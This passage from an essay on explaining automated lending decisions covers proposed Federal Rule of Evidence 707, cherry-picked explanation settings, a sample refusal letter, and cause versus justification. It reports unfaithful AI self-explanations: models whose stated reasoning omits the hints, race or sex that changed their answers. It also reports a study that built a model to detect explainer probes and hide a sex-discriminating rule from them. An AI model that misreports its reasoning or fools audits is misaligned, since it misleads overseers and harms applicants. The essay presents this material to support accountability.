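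Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published it for comment in August 2025. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice argued that the rule could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others worried that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) wanted standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt terms designed for human experts.

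On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft for further study. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and could rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances. A draft note tells judges what to consider:

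- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system;
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works.

According to the note, judges should usually find that a party has not proved a system reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But the party may overcome this with an expert who describes the training and with validation studies that show a low error rate. A lender could therefore get a network's output admitted without any evidence about its hidden layers.

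The revised draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would need another round of public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

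Judges also have little precedent. None of the American rulings that Afroze analyses depended on activations. Besides the three disputes over source code, they concern a reoffending score used in sentencing, the reliability of DNA software, and a face-recognition match that the court treated as a lead for a detective to confirm. Afroze chose the rulings to illustrate patterns, so the survey doesn't rule out that a court or regulator has relied on activations.

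### When the operator chooses the method

An operator usually explains its decision first and can choose a method that suits its interests. The toy bank, for example, could pick the baseline that gives the district an attribution of zero. Nannini notes that companies have strong incentives to limit what they disclose.

Trying several settings makes a convenient result likely. Suppose a fifth of all defensible settings would leave the district off the list of main factors. If an expert tries ten of these settings and the results are independent, the probability that at least one omits the district is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The expert can then present only that analysis without saying anything false.

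A dishonest operator could build a model that misleads the explanation method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on artificial variations of a person's data, many of which resemble no real person. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these variations, then built a model that applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the artificial cases. As a result, the explanations tended to show the harmless rule. In one test, which used credit data, the hidden rule discriminated by sex. This kind of evasion is harder when the method reruns real applications with realistic changes.

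Applicants' experts have the same incentive to choose favourable settings, though they usually have less access and less money. A court can reduce the problem by fixing the question and the method before anyone sees results, or by appointing its own expert, as the Vienna court did. It can also require each side to disclose every analysis it ran. Mahale's flip rates would show how much the choice of settings mattered, provided someone other than the operator lists the acceptable ones.

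### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

An easier option for an operator that uses a language model is to ask the model why it refused the application. The answer will usually be fluent and relevant, but it is more output from the same network, and training the network to sound reasonable doesn't ensure that its answer describes the calculation that led to the refusal.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek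 R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test would be easy to adapt to lending decisions, with a name or a county in place of the hint.

Karvonen and Marks's 2025 résumé experiment is closer to a legal dispute. Race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions about 63 people, but none of its explanations for those decisions mentioned either. An employer that relayed the explanations would have given those people an incomplete account at best.

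Šekrst (2026) examined when a model's statement about itself counts as evidence and set two conditions: the statement must refer to the system that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. Šekrst tested two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, at 66 points during their initial training and after three later stages. Forty prompts about the models' descriptions of themselves, including whether they were conscious, produced about 90,000 continuations. No model met both conditions. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the huge initial training texts but common in the small sets of example dialogues used later. Removing the formatting that marks each speaker's turn changed the answers more than any rewording of the question did.

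Those models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a claim about consciousness is harder to check than a claim about a loan. But the condition about dependence is easy to apply to a loan refusal. If the model's stated reason is heavy debts, the bank can lower the debts in the application, run it again, and see whether both the decision and the stated reason change. If changing the county alone produces an approval, that reason was at least incomplete. The bank can use stated reasons to choose what to test, and should put in its letter only those that pass.

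### A notice to the refused applicant

For the toy network, the bank knows every cause and can write an accurate letter. Under the GDPR, it might read:

> On 3 March we refused your application for a loan. Our software made this decision automatically, using your yearly income (30,000), your debts (20,000) and the district where you live (district 1). You gave us the first two on your application form, and we worked out the district from your address. You scored 0, and we lend to people who score at least 1. Higher debts lower the score, and so does living in district 1. A higher income would have raised yours. We would have approved the loan if your income had been 35,000, if your debts had been 16,600, or if your address had been in district 0, with the other facts unchanged. These figures apply to the version of our software that we used on 3 March. We may change it, so they do not guarantee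 a loan in future. If any of these facts is wrong, or you think we should not have counted it, you can tell us. A member of staff with the power to change the decision will look at your case and at anything you send us. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

The letter doesn't mention the hidden units, and the applicant loses nothing by that. A notice under Regulation B could be much shorter.

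Other omissions matter more. The letter lists single changes and leaves out combinations of smaller ones that would also have been enough. It doesn't say how often people with a score of 0 repay their loans, so the applicant can't tell whether the software predicts anything. The letter also gives no reason for counting the district, and it doesn't disclose that most minority applicants live in district 1. The applicant has no way to check any of the figures either. An authority or a court's expert could examine most of these matters with evidence that would not fit in a letter:

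| What the letter leaves open | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Whether the three changes really lead to approval | Reruns of the recorded version |
| Whether the district acts only through h2 | Patching h2 and h3 separately |
| Whether similar applicants got loans | Other applicants' replay records, without their names |
| Whether the district stands in for ethnicity | Approval rates by ethnic group and district |
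| Whether the score predicts repayment | Repayment records of past borrowers |

Only the patching requires access to hidden layers. If the bank used a language model to make the decision, the letter would be harder to write, because the "facts used" could be any part of a thousand-token input. The bank would have to choose which phrases to vary, and it should say which ones it tested.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

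Even with all this evidence, the applicant could still ask why living in district 1 should be a reason to refuse anyone a loan. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a paper from a conference on neural networks, objects to the right to an explanation on similar grounds. It argues that legal explanations presuppose both an intelligible cause and a justification, and that most machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide either. If so, counterfactuals like those in the letter would not show that a statistical pattern is a legitimate reason. The paper accepts that explanations may help auditors but considers them an insufficient legal foundation for accountability. It proposes a four-part framework for judging whether explanations are legally adequate.

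The toy network supports part of this argument. The causal account is complete. The district adds one to h2, which takes one from the score. A trained network might also have learned this effect from past lending data, for example because more borrowers in district 1 had defaulted. Neither fact shows that the bank may fairly hold the neighbours' defaults against this applicant. A more precise patching experiment wouldn't help, because the answer depends on equality law and on what the bank can defend as a lending policy.

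The usual reply is that an explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision, and the Court of Justice derived the right to an explanation from that purpose. Nannini describes a related argument by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who grounds the right in "informed self-advocacy". She argues that people subject to rules they didn't choose need explanations to represent their interests and hold decision-makers to account. On this view, the letter has to give the applicant something to dispute, and the bank can justify its decision when challenged. Applicants who know that their district affected the decision can say that the address is out of date or argue that the district is a proxy for ethnicity. Without the causal account, nobody outside the bank would know that the use of the district needed justifying.

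This reply is persuasive where the law has a standard the applicant can appeal to, but weaker where it has none. Suppose a language model marks people down for writing in short sentences, and the bank says so in its letter. The applicant would know what happened but might have no legal argument against it. Contesting a decision also takes time and money, which few people would spend on a ten-euro phone contract. Nannini cites several scholars who would rather give more of the work to auditors and regulators.

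The gap between cause and justification also exists in human decisions. A loan officer who says "I don't lend in district 1" has given a true cause but no justification, and Nannini reports an argument that the same demand for reasons should apply to people and machines. Unlike the officer, a network can't try to defend its rule, so someone at the bank has to. The letter could therefore include a sentence, approved by a named manager, on why the bank counts the district. If no manager will approve one, the bank has good reason to remove the district from its model.
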